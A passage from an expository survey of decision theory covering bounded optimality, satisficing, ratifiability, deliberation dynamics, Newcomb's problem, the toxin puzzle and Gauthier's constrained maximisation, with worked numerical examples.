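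The definition helps with a problem in Putnam's version. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected in 1972 that an automaton is in only one Total State at a time, whereas a person can believe that it is raining and want a drink at the same time. Lewis's definition lets a person be in many states at once. It also requires more than the right behaviour. A device that looked up every act in one enormous table could match the man's movements without having separate states that cause them as X and Y do. But the man need not calculate an expected utility, as long as his states interact roughly as the theory describes.

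### Putnam against complete preferences

Twenty years after giving his machine a preference function, Putnam argued against the idea that a rational person must have a complete one. In his lecture *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, he rejects the axiom that if x is not preferred to y, and y is not preferred to z, then x is not preferred to z. This axiom forces the agent to place every option on a single scale, with ties wherever she has no preference.

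Putnam imagines someone torn between a life of sensual pleasure and a life of religious self-denial. He is sure that if he chose the life of pleasure, he would prefer a beautiful and responsive lover (x) to a plain and unresponsive one (y). But he has no preference between either of these and the religious life (z). This breaks the axiom, because he prefers x to y without preferring x to z or z to y.

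Suppose an agent prefers x to y, but doesn't prefer x to z or z to y. A decision theorist may try to show that he is irrational by moving him from x to y in two steps. He can't complain if someone gives him z instead of x, because he doesn't prefer x to z. He can't complain if the same person then gives him y instead of z, because he doesn't prefer z to y. He has accepted both steps and ended up with y, although he could have had x, which he prefers.

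Putnam answers that he can complain at the first step. When he chooses between ways of life he is deciding who to be, and it matters to him that he makes this decision himself. Someone who gives him z because he has not yet formed a preference takes the decision away from him. Putnam also considers the reply that an ideally rational agent would already have made all such decisions. He thinks such a person would have stopped growing, and he refuses to make that part of the definition of rationality.

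This defeats the argument as Putnam states it, but the decision theorist can change the story so that nobody decides for the agent. Suppose he holds x and is free to trade. He may trade x for z, since he does not prefer x to z, and then z for y, since he does not prefer z to y. He made both choices himself and is still worse off. Putnam's example suggests a second defence. If trading x for z is a decision to become a religious person, he now prefers z to y and will refuse the second trade. This defence works for choices that change what a person wants, but it does not help Jane, who cannot rank £10 against a long-shot gamble and will probably be just as undecided after trading one for the other.

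Jane can protect herself by looking at the whole series of trades. If she has given up £10.01 for the gamble, she can refuse to trade the gamble for £10, since that would leave her with less than she started with. Because she has no preference either way, she may make each trade but does not have to. Someone with circular preferences is worse off, because she wants to make every trade in the circle. So the argument shows that people with incomplete preferences need to remember what they have given up, not that they must rank everything.

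In the same lecture, Putnam raises a difficulty for anyone who defends a decision rule by its long-run results. In a case he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, a person must draw one card from one of two packs of 25. In the first pack, 24 cards bring eternal happiness and one brings everlasting misery. In the second pack the numbers are reversed. Everyone would draw from the first pack, but she will draw only once, so how often she would succeed over many draws seems irrelevant. Peirce answered that a rational person identifies with a whole community, which will do well if its members follow the probabilities. Putnam finds it incredible that someone facing torture would choose the first pack for that reason. He thinks that one ought to act on the probabilities and that no further reason can be given. If he is right, a good average record over many cases, of the kind Neyman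 offered his inspector, cannot be the whole reason for following a rule in a case that will never recur.

### Stopping rules and the cost of thinking

Even an agent with complete preferences needs time to work out which option best satisfies them. The economist Herbert Simon started from this point in "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955). He proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning that they set an *aspiration level*, look at options one after another, and take the first that reaches it. They raise the level if good options are easy to find and lower it if the search goes badly.

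One of Simon's examples was the sale of a house. Suppose a seller receives one offer a week, each week costs her £2,000, and every offer between £200,000 and £300,000 is equally likely. If she accepts anything above £250,000, she will on average wait two weeks and sell for £275,000, which leaves her £271,000 after the cost of waiting. The best minimum is £280,000. She will then on average wait five weeks, sell for £290,000 and keep £280,000. But to find that minimum, she has to know the range of offers and solve for the price at which the expected gain from waiting another week equals the cost. The £250,000 minimum leaves her with £9,000 less on average, but she can use it without knowing the range or doing the calculation.

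In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian credit Simon with a useful description of how people and firms behave, but find no general account in his work of how an agent with limited time *should* be built. One can sometimes calculate the best aspiration level, as in the house sale, but the calculation assumes that the agent searches by aspiration levels, and a different design might do better.

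The statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which maximises it after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation. His example was a chess program that has to decide which lines of play to examine before its time runs out. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, a perfect type II player examines whichever lines lead it to the best move it could find in the time. But working out in advance which lines those are may take more calculation than the game itself. Good's own proposal for chess was simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal.

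If deciding takes time, the agent should decide how long to spend on it. That decision also takes time, so she should decide how long to spend on *that*, and so on without end. The economist Barton Lipman addressed this regress in a 1991 paper, "How to Decide How to Decide How to...". He modelled an agent whose options include ways of refining her own view of her options, and showed that under suitable assumptions one can combine all the levels into a single decision problem and represent her as choosing optimally in it from her own point of view. A theorist can therefore describe the agent consistently as an optimiser, but the result gives her no way to carry out infinitely many deliberations, so she still has to stop somewhere.

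### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian stop the regress by optimising an agent's program instead of its individual acts or thoughts. Designers control the program directly, so they should ask which program does best on the machine they have.

An *agent function* assigns an act to each history of observations, including the act of doing nothing yet. Let Agent(l, M) be the agent function that results from running program l on machine M. Let E be a class of environments with a probability for each, and let U give the utility of everything that happens. V is the expected utility of an agent function in those environments. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that can run on M has a higher value of

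V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, maximises V over all agent functions, including those that no program on M can produce. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with tournament chess on a personal computer. A program that searches every line to the end would find the right move but lose on time, so it has a low value under their definition. A best program must exist, because a machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs.

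They also worked out a class of small cases. A program is a series of decision rules, each with a quality (the expected reward from the act it recommends) and a running time. When the deadline arrives, the agent does what the best completed rule recommends. There are three rules:

| Rule | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| r2 | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| r3 | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

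The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. A program that runs only r3 finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A program that runs only r2, which is quicker but cruder, finishes with probability 0.5 and has a higher value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running r1 and then r2 also gives 0.25, since the agent has a poor answer ready after two seconds and a fair one after seven. No program made from these rules has a value above 0.25.

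If the machine runs twice as fast, r3 takes 3.5 seconds and its value rises to 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, while r2 reaches only 0.375, so the slow rule wins. It also wins on the original machine if the agent knows that she has eight seconds. Which rule is rational therefore depends on the machine and the environment. The best program also does not always produce the best act. On the original machine, whenever the deadline falls after nine seconds, an agent running r2 acts on a worse recommendation than r3 would have produced.

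This standard could be awkward to use, since each new computer might need a new program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, which a program has if it matches the best program for the original machine when run on one that is faster by some fixed factor. For the three rules, they build a program that runs r1, r1 again and then r3. On a machine four times as fast, it has r1's answer after half a second and r3's after 2.75 seconds. At every moment its answer is at least as good as that of r1 followed by r2 on the original machine. The same construction works for many different deadlines, so a designer who does not know the deadline can compensate with a faster machine.

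Bounded optimality ends the regress for the agent, who just runs her program. The designer must still find the best program, which may be far harder than any problem the program will have to solve. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they could not name the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. Bounded optimality is therefore a standard for judging programs, and it describes an actual agent only if design, learning or evolution has brought her close to it.

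The formal setup also assumes, as Wald's theory does, that the environment responds only to the agent's acts. Two programs that produce the same acts at the same times must therefore have the same value, so the definition excludes a predictor who reads the agent's program and rewards one of the two but not the other. Game theorists were by then studying players with limited memory, and their models also replace the choice of an act with the choice of a program.

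### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have since turned bounded optimality into a method for explaining human thought. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths stated it in general form in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). The researcher first specifies the problem a person faces, the mental operations that person can use, and the time and effort they take. She then works out which way of combining those operations best balances good results against time and effort, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises her assumptions if the two don't match.

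Edward Vul and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to guesswork in *One and Done?* (2014). They assumed that people cannot calculate probabilities exactly but can imagine possible outcomes, with more likely outcomes coming to mind more often. Suppose that one of two options will pay off, the first with probability 0.7, and that each imagined outcome takes a second. Someone who imagines one outcome and bets on it will be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she imagines three and follows the majority, she will be right about 61% of the time. If each bet takes another 10 seconds to place, she will win about 190 bets an hour by imagining one outcome, about 170 by imagining three, and 180 by guessing blindly. She therefore does best over many bets by imagining one outcome, although an observer who saw only one bet would think her careless.

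Such an explanation is only as good as its assumptions about how long mental operations take. If imagining an outcome took three seconds, blind guessing would win more bets than imagining one outcome before each bet. A researcher who can choose these times after seeing the behaviour can make almost any habit look optimal, much as an interpreter can make Maurice's circular preferences consistent by describing his outcomes in fine enough detail. To test whether a person runs the best program for her mind, one needs to measure the times independently, such as by timing the same operations when she does other tasks.

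## Deliberation and intervention as parts of the decision problem, from 1969

Savage's agent affects the world only through her acts, and so does a program on Russell and Subramanian's machine. Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, does not fit this description. The agent's choice cannot cause the prediction, which was made earlier, and the prediction cannot cause her choice, because she never sees it. Unless the predictor's record is luck, something about the agent must both lead her to choose as she does and give the predictor a clue. To say what she should do, a theorist has to identify this common cause and determine whether her deliberation can make her choice independent of it.

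### Acts that survive the decision to do them

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) had already given the agent probabilities for her own acts, whereas Savage's agent has probabilities only for states. EDT's formula needs the probabilities for acts because P(o | a) involves dividing by P(a). But Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the formula sometimes picks the wrong act. In his second edition (1983) he added a test of whether an act is *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has finally decided to do it.

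Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made the test exact. Let K run over the states that the agent's acts do not influence, and let V(b, K) be the value of doing b in state K. On the supposition that she decides on a, the act b is worth

U(b | a) = Σ P(K | a) × V(b, K)

An act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as high as U(b | a) for every alternative b. If the agent in Newcomb's problem decides to take only the opaque box, she is 99% sure that it contains the million. That box is then worth 990,000 to her and both boxes are worth 991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she decides to take both boxes, they are worth 11,000 and the opaque box alone is worth 10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

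Jeffrey hoped in this way to get the causal theorist's answer without a causal formula. However, as Skyrms points out, applying the test requires a causal judgement about which states the acts cannot influence. Someone who has made that judgement could use CDT's formula directly. The test also assumes that the agent does what she decides to do. In an example by Bas van Fraassen, which Jeffrey himself reported, two clones play a prisoner's dilemma. A clone who has decided to cooperate may still slip and defect. If her slips tend to match the other clone's, defecting remains bad news even after she has decided.

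### Agents who know their own minds

Ellery Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that evidential decision theory gives the causal theorist's answer if the agent knows her own beliefs and desires. A common cause can influence a deliberate act only by influencing the beliefs and desires behind it. Once the agent knows them, the act gives her no further evidence about the cause.

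Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Half the population has the desire. Of these people, 80% carry the gene and 90% smoke, whether or not they carry it. Of the others, 20% carry the gene and 10% smoke, again regardless of the gene. Then 74% of smokers carry the gene but only 26% of non-smokers do, so smoking is evidence of having the gene. But a woman who notices that she wants to smoke knows she is in the first half, where 80% carry the gene whether they smoke or not. Her self-knowledge *screens off* the act from the gene. If she would enjoy smoking, EDT's formula now favours it. Philosophers call this argument the "tickle defence", where the tickle is the desire she notices.

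The defence fails if the correlation goes beyond what the agent can notice. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, gives the example of a predictor who considers both what the agent feels inclined to do and whether she will follow through. Even when she knows her inclination, her act still gives her evidence about the prediction. The defence also doesn't help an onlooker. Jordan Howard Sobel argued in *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) that even ideal evidential and causal maximisers would sometimes hope for different things when somebody else acts.

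Eells later modelled an agent who learns about her inclinations while she deliberates and recalculates as she goes. Skyrms gives a simple case in which CDT's and EDT's formulas still disagree after such deliberation. A demon who never errs has predicted whether the agent will do act 1 or act 2. If the demon predicted the act she does, she gets 1 for act 1 or 2 for act 2. Otherwise she gets nothing. She begins 90% confident that she will do act 1, so CDT's formula gives act 1 a value of 0.9 and act 2 a value of 0.2. As she becomes surer of act 1, these values approach 1 and 0. But EDT's formula gives 1 and 2 throughout, since either act would be certain to match the prediction. Skyrms proved that no coherent model of deliberation in which the relevant conditional probabilities change continuously can make the formulas agree at the end from every starting point.

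### Deliberation as a repeated computation

The example also shows that a causal theorist's choice may depend on how likely she initially thinks she is to choose each act. Both acts are ratifiable, and an agent who began less than two-thirds confident that she would choose act 1 would have leaned towards act 2. In other cases neither act is ratifiable. The best known, Death in Damascus, comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man rides to Aleppo overnight and finds Death waiting for him.

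Suppose the man is certain that Death has correctly predicted where he will be. Surviving is worth 1 to him and dying 0. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo, and therefore also that Death is waiting there. Going to Aleppo has an expected value of 1 − p, and staying in Damascus has an expected value of p. If p is 0.7, he should stay. But as he becomes more inclined to stay, p falls, and once it drops below 1/2 he should go.

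Skyrms treated deliberation as a calculation that the agent repeats, each time with her latest probabilities for her own acts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has an online calculator, *Deliberation Dynamics*, that uses one such procedure. It first works out the value of the present state of indecision, which is the average value of the acts weighted by their current probabilities. Any act worth more than this average gets a boost equal to the difference. The new probability of an act A is

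P′(A) = (k × P(A) + boost of A) / (k + sum of all boosts)

where a larger k makes the agent change her mind more slowly. Let k be 1, and start the man at p = 0.7. His state of indecision is worth 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Staying is worth 0.7, so it gets a boost of 0.28, and p falls to 0.7/1.28, or about 0.55. The next two rounds bring it to 0.52 and 0.51. It settles at 1/2, where both cities are worth the same and he has no reason to change. If the journey costs 0.1, Aleppo is worth 0.9 − p, and he comes to rest at p = 0.45.

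A rule that only ranks acts would use the man's initial credence to select a city, even though choosing that city would make him think it the wrong one. *Back to ratificationism?*, also by Schwarz, has a sharper example with a white box and a black box. The agent thinks the white box is equally likely to hold a million dollars or one dollar, so opening it has an expected payoff of $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But if she chooses the white box, she learns that the predictor has almost certainly put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black one. In Skyrms's model, she feeds this information back into the calculation before she acts. The result is a state of the agent, which may or may not be a decision to perform a particular act.

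Even if deliberation leaves the man undecided, he must still go to one of the cities. *Dynamic Deliberation*, a commentary on Skyrms's work, suggests reading the final probabilities as the best estimate of what he would do if forced to choose. Schwarz objects in *Dicing with death* that if deliberation ends in indecision, something other than deliberation must break the tie. If Death can foresee that too, the man is certain to die, and his state of indecision is worth 0, although each city still looks worth 1/2 to him. Arif Ahmed imagines offering the man a coin whose fall Death cannot predict. Using it to choose the city would give him an even chance of survival, which is surely worth a small fee. But once his deliberation has settled, each city already seems to offer the same chance for free, so by CDT's formula he should not pay, however often he repeats the calculation.

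The same methods connect individual choice with game theory. Robert Aumann considered players who each receive some private information and then maximise expected utility. If they all know this about one another and begin with the same probabilities, their acts form a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning that a player who learned only which act she was going to do would have no reason to switch. Skyrms isolated the step in Aumann's argument that concerns a single agent. Someone who knows that she will maximise expected utility whatever she learns, and also knows how she will break ties, must already be certain that she will do a ratifiable act. So if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect, such an agent is certain from the start that she will take both boxes. She gives one-boxing probability zero, so EDT's formula assigns it no value and cannot rank it above two-boxing. Where no act is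 ratifiable, as in Damascus, an agent cannot have such self-knowledge.

### Whether an agent can predict her own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If an agent knows her own beliefs and desires and is sure that she will choose rationally, she can work out what she will do, and the other acts are no longer open to her. Levi concluded that she can choose between acts only if she assigns no probabilities to them. If he is right, Skyrms's calculation cannot start, because it needs those probabilities.

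Another argument for Levi's thesis concerns bets, which Ramsey and others used to measure belief. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, which she likes equally, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she has tea. She will pay almost £10 for it and then have tea, so the price does not measure how likely she thought she was to choose tea before the offer. But this may only mean that betting is a poor way to measure such a belief, since the ticket gives her a new reason to choose tea.

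Jeffrey similarly concluded late in life that people in Newcomb's problem know so much about the correlation between their acts and the predictions that they cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*, replies that an agent's beliefs about her present acts differ from ordinary forecasts, because becoming confident that she will take both boxes is closely tied to what makes her take them. She can therefore create new evidence by making up her mind, and this evidence can outweigh anything her past suggested. On Joyce's view, she can have probabilities for her acts and still be free to change them.

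In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) takes a middle position. He had defended a principle like Levi's since the 1970s, but he now allows that people can predict many of their own acts. Someone can be sure that she will brush her teeth tonight, and she can predict a less routine act by predicting the beliefs and desires she will have at the time. He excludes only the act she is deciding on now, because her probability for that act does not affect which act is best. Death in Damascus seems to be a counterexample, since the man's credence about where he will go determines his credence about where Death is.

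### Choosing as intervening

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Meek and Glymour traced the dispute between EDT and CDT to a disagreement about what a choice is. They argued that both sides can calculate expected utility with ordinary conditional probabilities, but EDT conditions on the act, while CDT conditions on an intervention that brings the act about. In the graphs below, an arrow means that one thing directly influences another.

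| What the choice is | Causal graph |
|---|---|
| An ordinary event | prediction ← disposition → act |
| An intervention | prediction ← disposition; intervention → act |

In a causal graph, the probability of a whole course of events is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. For a disposition c, an act a and a prediction m, the first graph gives

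P(c, a, m) = P(c) × P(a | c) × P(m | c)

An intervention replaces the usual causes of the act, so the middle factor drops out:

P(c, m | do(a)) = P(c) × P(m | c)

Suppose half of all people are disposed to take one box, everyone acts on her disposition, and the predictor reads dispositions with 99% accuracy. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability of the million is 0.99. Given that she *intervenes* to take either one box or both, it is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The expected value of intervening is then 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both.

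This makes the dispute about the agent's causal make-up. An agent who conditions on an intervention treats her choice as having a source that her disposition does not influence. (FDT also uses an intervention, but on the output of the agent's decision function.) Stern admits that somebody facing Newcomb's predictor has no reason to believe her choice has such a source, since the predictor has succeeded with people just like her. A defender of the intervention view can answer that only interventions are genuine choices and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should choose as if she were intervening, however unlikely she thinks this is. That leads her to two-box, but it requires her to set aside what she believes about herself.

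Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended the approach to people who consult crystal balls or meet time travellers. Such cases are difficult because the agent already has evidence about the effects of her choice. In an example from Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Suppose a baby is underweight if the mother smokes or the baby has a dangerous genetic condition, and only then, and that one baby in ten has the condition. The baby must have the condition if the woman does not smoke, but the probability is only one in ten if she does. This holds even if her smoking is an intervention, so EDT's formula favours smoking, although smoking cannot prevent the condition. Stern proposes a different way of updating on such evidence and justifies it with a different conception of choice.

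Stern pointed out in 2017 that uncertainty about the causal model creates another problem, which Schwarz illustrates with numbers in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. An agent finds two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, she has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and an independent 0.9 chance of cancer. Under the second, both chances are 0.1. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.5. But if she supposes that she intervenes to smoke, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and her credence in cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She would then avoid smoking because of a correlation that exists only in her beliefs.

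Stern's remedy in 2017 was to calculate separately under each causal hypothesis K and average the results by the agent's present credences:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(o | do(a), K) × V(o)]

The outer sum runs over the hypotheses and the inner one over the outcomes. The probability of cancer is now 0.5 whatever she does. *The Chances of Choices* explores another remedy. Stern suggests that just before a genuine choice, every option must have the same chance. Both hypotheses would then give her intervention a chance of 0.5, so supposing that she intervenes would favour neither. Stern concedes that this may seem naive to anyone who has studied free will, because people come to decisions with dispositions from their genes and upbringing. He leaves open whether the suggestion is true.

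Schwarz thinks decision theory should do without interventions. The agent's disposition might fully determine her act, and the predictor might make its rare mistakes because it has imperfect information about that disposition. Nothing in the causal model could then serve as an intervention on the act, but she would still have a decision to make. He notes that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody believes they are free from prior causes. If something does break the link between disposition and act, it may be a random electrical fluctuation in the agent's muscles. This is technically an intervention, but she does not control it, so it would be absurd for her to evaluate her options by supposing that it occurs.

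Stern's 2017 formula does not need do(a) either. If the hypotheses include "the million is there" and "the million is not there", two-boxing yields 1,000 more than one-boxing under each, even when the agent conditions on the ordinary act. The result is close to the versions of CDT that Lewis and Skyrms had proposed by the early 1980s. Under Schwarz's argument, causal graphs remain useful for stating the hypotheses, but a causal theorist no longer has to claim that the agent stands outside the causal order.

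### The decision as a cause of the prediction

Spohn adds the agent's decision to the graph as a variable of its own, separate from the act. He calls the result a *reflexive* model. The variable stands for her whole decision situation, the beliefs and desires that end in an intention. Eells had used such a variable as well, but the two put it in different places:

| | Causal graph |
|---|---|
| Eells | prediction ← common cause → decision situation → act |
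| Spohn | prediction ← decision situation → act |

On Eells's graph, a self-aware agent takes both boxes. On Spohn's, her deciding on one box brings about the prediction that she will take one box, so a causal theorist should decide on one box and then carry out the decision. Spohn compares a variant of the smoking case in which the *desire* to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person who knew this would not keep the desire, and so would not smoke. (He applies the same reasoning to the toxin puzzle, a case about forming intentions.)

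An ordinary decision problem lists only acts and outside events, so Spohn has to explain what remains when one deletes the decision situation. He draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow records that the two had a common cause, which the smaller graph omits, and does not represent backward causation. He draws it in that direction, even though the prediction came first, because an arrow from the prediction to the act would disappear when the agent treats her act as free and cuts the arrows leading into it. An effect of the decision that came after the act would keep its arrow, and Spohn sees no reason why timing alone should matter. On the smaller graph, maximising expected utility again means taking one box.

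The difficulty for Spohn is that an agent may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them. He replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discover this when she deliberates, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach the opposite conclusion. The objection seems right when the predictor relies on the agent's temperament or education. These may incline her one way, but the decision she makes in front of the boxes comes too late to cause the prediction, so Eells's graph fits better.

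### Predictors who detect a theory or run a copy

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) has the predictor detect something more stable, the decision theory that the agent follows. He uses structural equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes and an *error term* for everything the model leaves out. An agent is one complete setting of the error terms. Her decision theory and her beliefs about the world are two further variables, which together determine her act. Sjölander judges a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker gave it to everybody.

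In Newcomb's problem, let x be the sure sum and z the large one. Sjölander's CDT agents take both boxes, and his EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would be higher if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. CDT gives the better average result if

Δ < x/z

With the usual amounts, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor uses only age and education, changing people's decision theory does not change the predictions, so Δ is zero and people who follow CDT are $1,000 better off on average. But if the predictor can detect signs of the theory itself, perhaps in eye movements or brain activity, Δ might be 0.1, and people who follow EDT would be $99,000 better off on average. A causal theorist can accept this calculation and still take both boxes, just as she can approve of cultivating a one-boxing disposition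 ahead of time.

Sjölander also proposes a *personal* decision theory, on which each agent maximises what she expects her act to bring about in her own case. CDT agents, as he defines them, maximise the average for the population. If smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, all his CDT agents smoke and 40% of them do badly, while personal agents who know which group they are in all do well. Much of this advantage comes from his definition of CDT, since most causal theorists would expect an agent to use whatever she knows about herself. Sjölander suspects that some of them already had the personal theory in mind.

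Neal starts from how a predictor could actually work. EDT and CDT conflict even when the predictor is only modestly accurate, as Lewis's figure of 0.5005 showed, and Neal argues that a predictor could be accurate enough with present technology by exploiting statistical patterns. He thinks one should clearly take both boxes in that case. But he argues that a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If functionalism is true, the simulation would be conscious too, so a person deciding between the boxes could not tell whether she was the participant or the simulation.

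CDT's formula then favours one box. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares only about how much money the real participant gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the participant, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is better when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which holds whenever s is above about one in a thousand. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal shows that she may do best to choose at random. His argument for one box depends on her not knowing which of the two she is. If she could be certain that she was the participant, CDT's formula would again favour both boxes, however exact the simulation had been.

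## Dispositions, plans and rules in the philosophy of agency, from 1983

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes an offer in which the payoff depends only on what the agent intends, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on a forecast of what she will do. A billionaire shows her a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. Once the money is in her account, she is free to change her mind and keep it without drinking.

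If she plans to collect the money and then pour the toxin away, she does not intend to drink it. The contract forbids her to promise somebody else that she will drink, hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, or ask a hypnotist to implant the intention. She also has no evidence that earlier winners drank more often than losers.

Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, and not an inner command that one can give at will. Once the money has been paid or withheld, the agent will have no reason to drink the toxin. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink. People cannot form an intention just because they would be paid for having it, any more than they can form a belief that way. If Kavka is right, an agent who judges each act by its effects will lose the million because she can foresee that she will see no reason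 to drink.

### Constrained maximisation

Ordinary cooperation can raise the same difficulty as the puzzle of the billionaire and the scanner. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. He will help her only if he expects her to help him in return. But she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, she does not care about him, and once he has helped her she will gain nothing by returning the favour. She is also a poor liar. If she always does what will make her life go best from then on, she cannot sincerely assure him of her help, so each of them harvests alone.

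Gauthier had proposed a remedy in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A *straightforward maximiser* chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given what she expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain more by exploiting them, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier asked which disposition a rational person would choose. His answer depends on people being "translucent", meaning that others can often tell which disposition they have. As Koons (1994) summarises the argument, someone is more likely to be taken for a constrained maximiser if she is one.

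The calculation uses a single prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| Outcome for the agent | Payoff |
|---|---|
| She defects and the other person cooperates | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 2/3 |
| Both defect | 1/3 |
| She cooperates and the other person defects | 0 |

Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, there is a probability p that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, there is a probability q that she mistakes him for one of her own kind and he exploits her. In all other cases both defect and get 1/3.

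A constrained maximiser therefore starts from 1/3. She gains another 1/3 if she meets and recognises one of her own kind, which has probability rp. She loses 1/3 if somebody exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3 and gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone, which has probability rq. Their expected payoffs are

constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

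straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

Subtracting 1/3 from each and multiplying by 3 shows that constraint pays when

rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq

This simplifies to rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4. A constrained maximiser then expects about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If only a quarter are constrained, the ratio must exceed 5, so the straightforward maximiser does better, with about 0.37 against 0.35.

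In the formula, r is a fact about other people that the agent cannot change. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument may hold only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, r depends on the choices that the formula is supposed to guide. With a ratio of 4, a person should adopt whichever disposition, constrained or straightforward, they expect everyone else to have. A population made up entirely of either type is therefore stable, and the formula does not show how people could get from one to the other.

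### Danielson's players

In *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson replaced these imaginary people with programs and ran them against one another in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. He wrote the programs in Prolog, a language based on logical rules. Philipps explains in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994) that each program has access to its opponent's strategy and can therefore predict its move, even though they meet only once.

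Gauthier's constrained maximiser becomes a *conditional cooperator*, which cooperates with any player that will cooperate with it. Danielson noticed that this program misses an easy gain, since it could safely exploit players that cooperate with everyone. His *reciprocal cooperator* exploits them and cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. Philipps compares a merchant who always sells at a fair price with one who does so only for customers who bargain.

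With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of Gauthier's fractions, the players in each row score as follows against the players in each column:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Conditional | Reciprocal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Reciprocal | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

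Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson answered with an evolutionary argument. He argued that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and that defectors survive by exploiting those unconditional cooperators. A society of reciprocal cooperators would eliminate both unconditional cooperators and defectors. Philipps finds this argument chilling when applied to people, since it recommends eliminating the careless to deprive swindlers of victims. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

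That conclusion bears on Gauthier's hopes for morality, but the programs are less informative about rational choice. They define a disposition exactly and show how well it does in a given population. But a program that cooperates conditionally follows its code, and has no occasion to reconsider when its turn comes. A person with the same disposition can still ask why she should help with her neighbour's harvest once he has brought in hers.

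### From a rational disposition to a rational act

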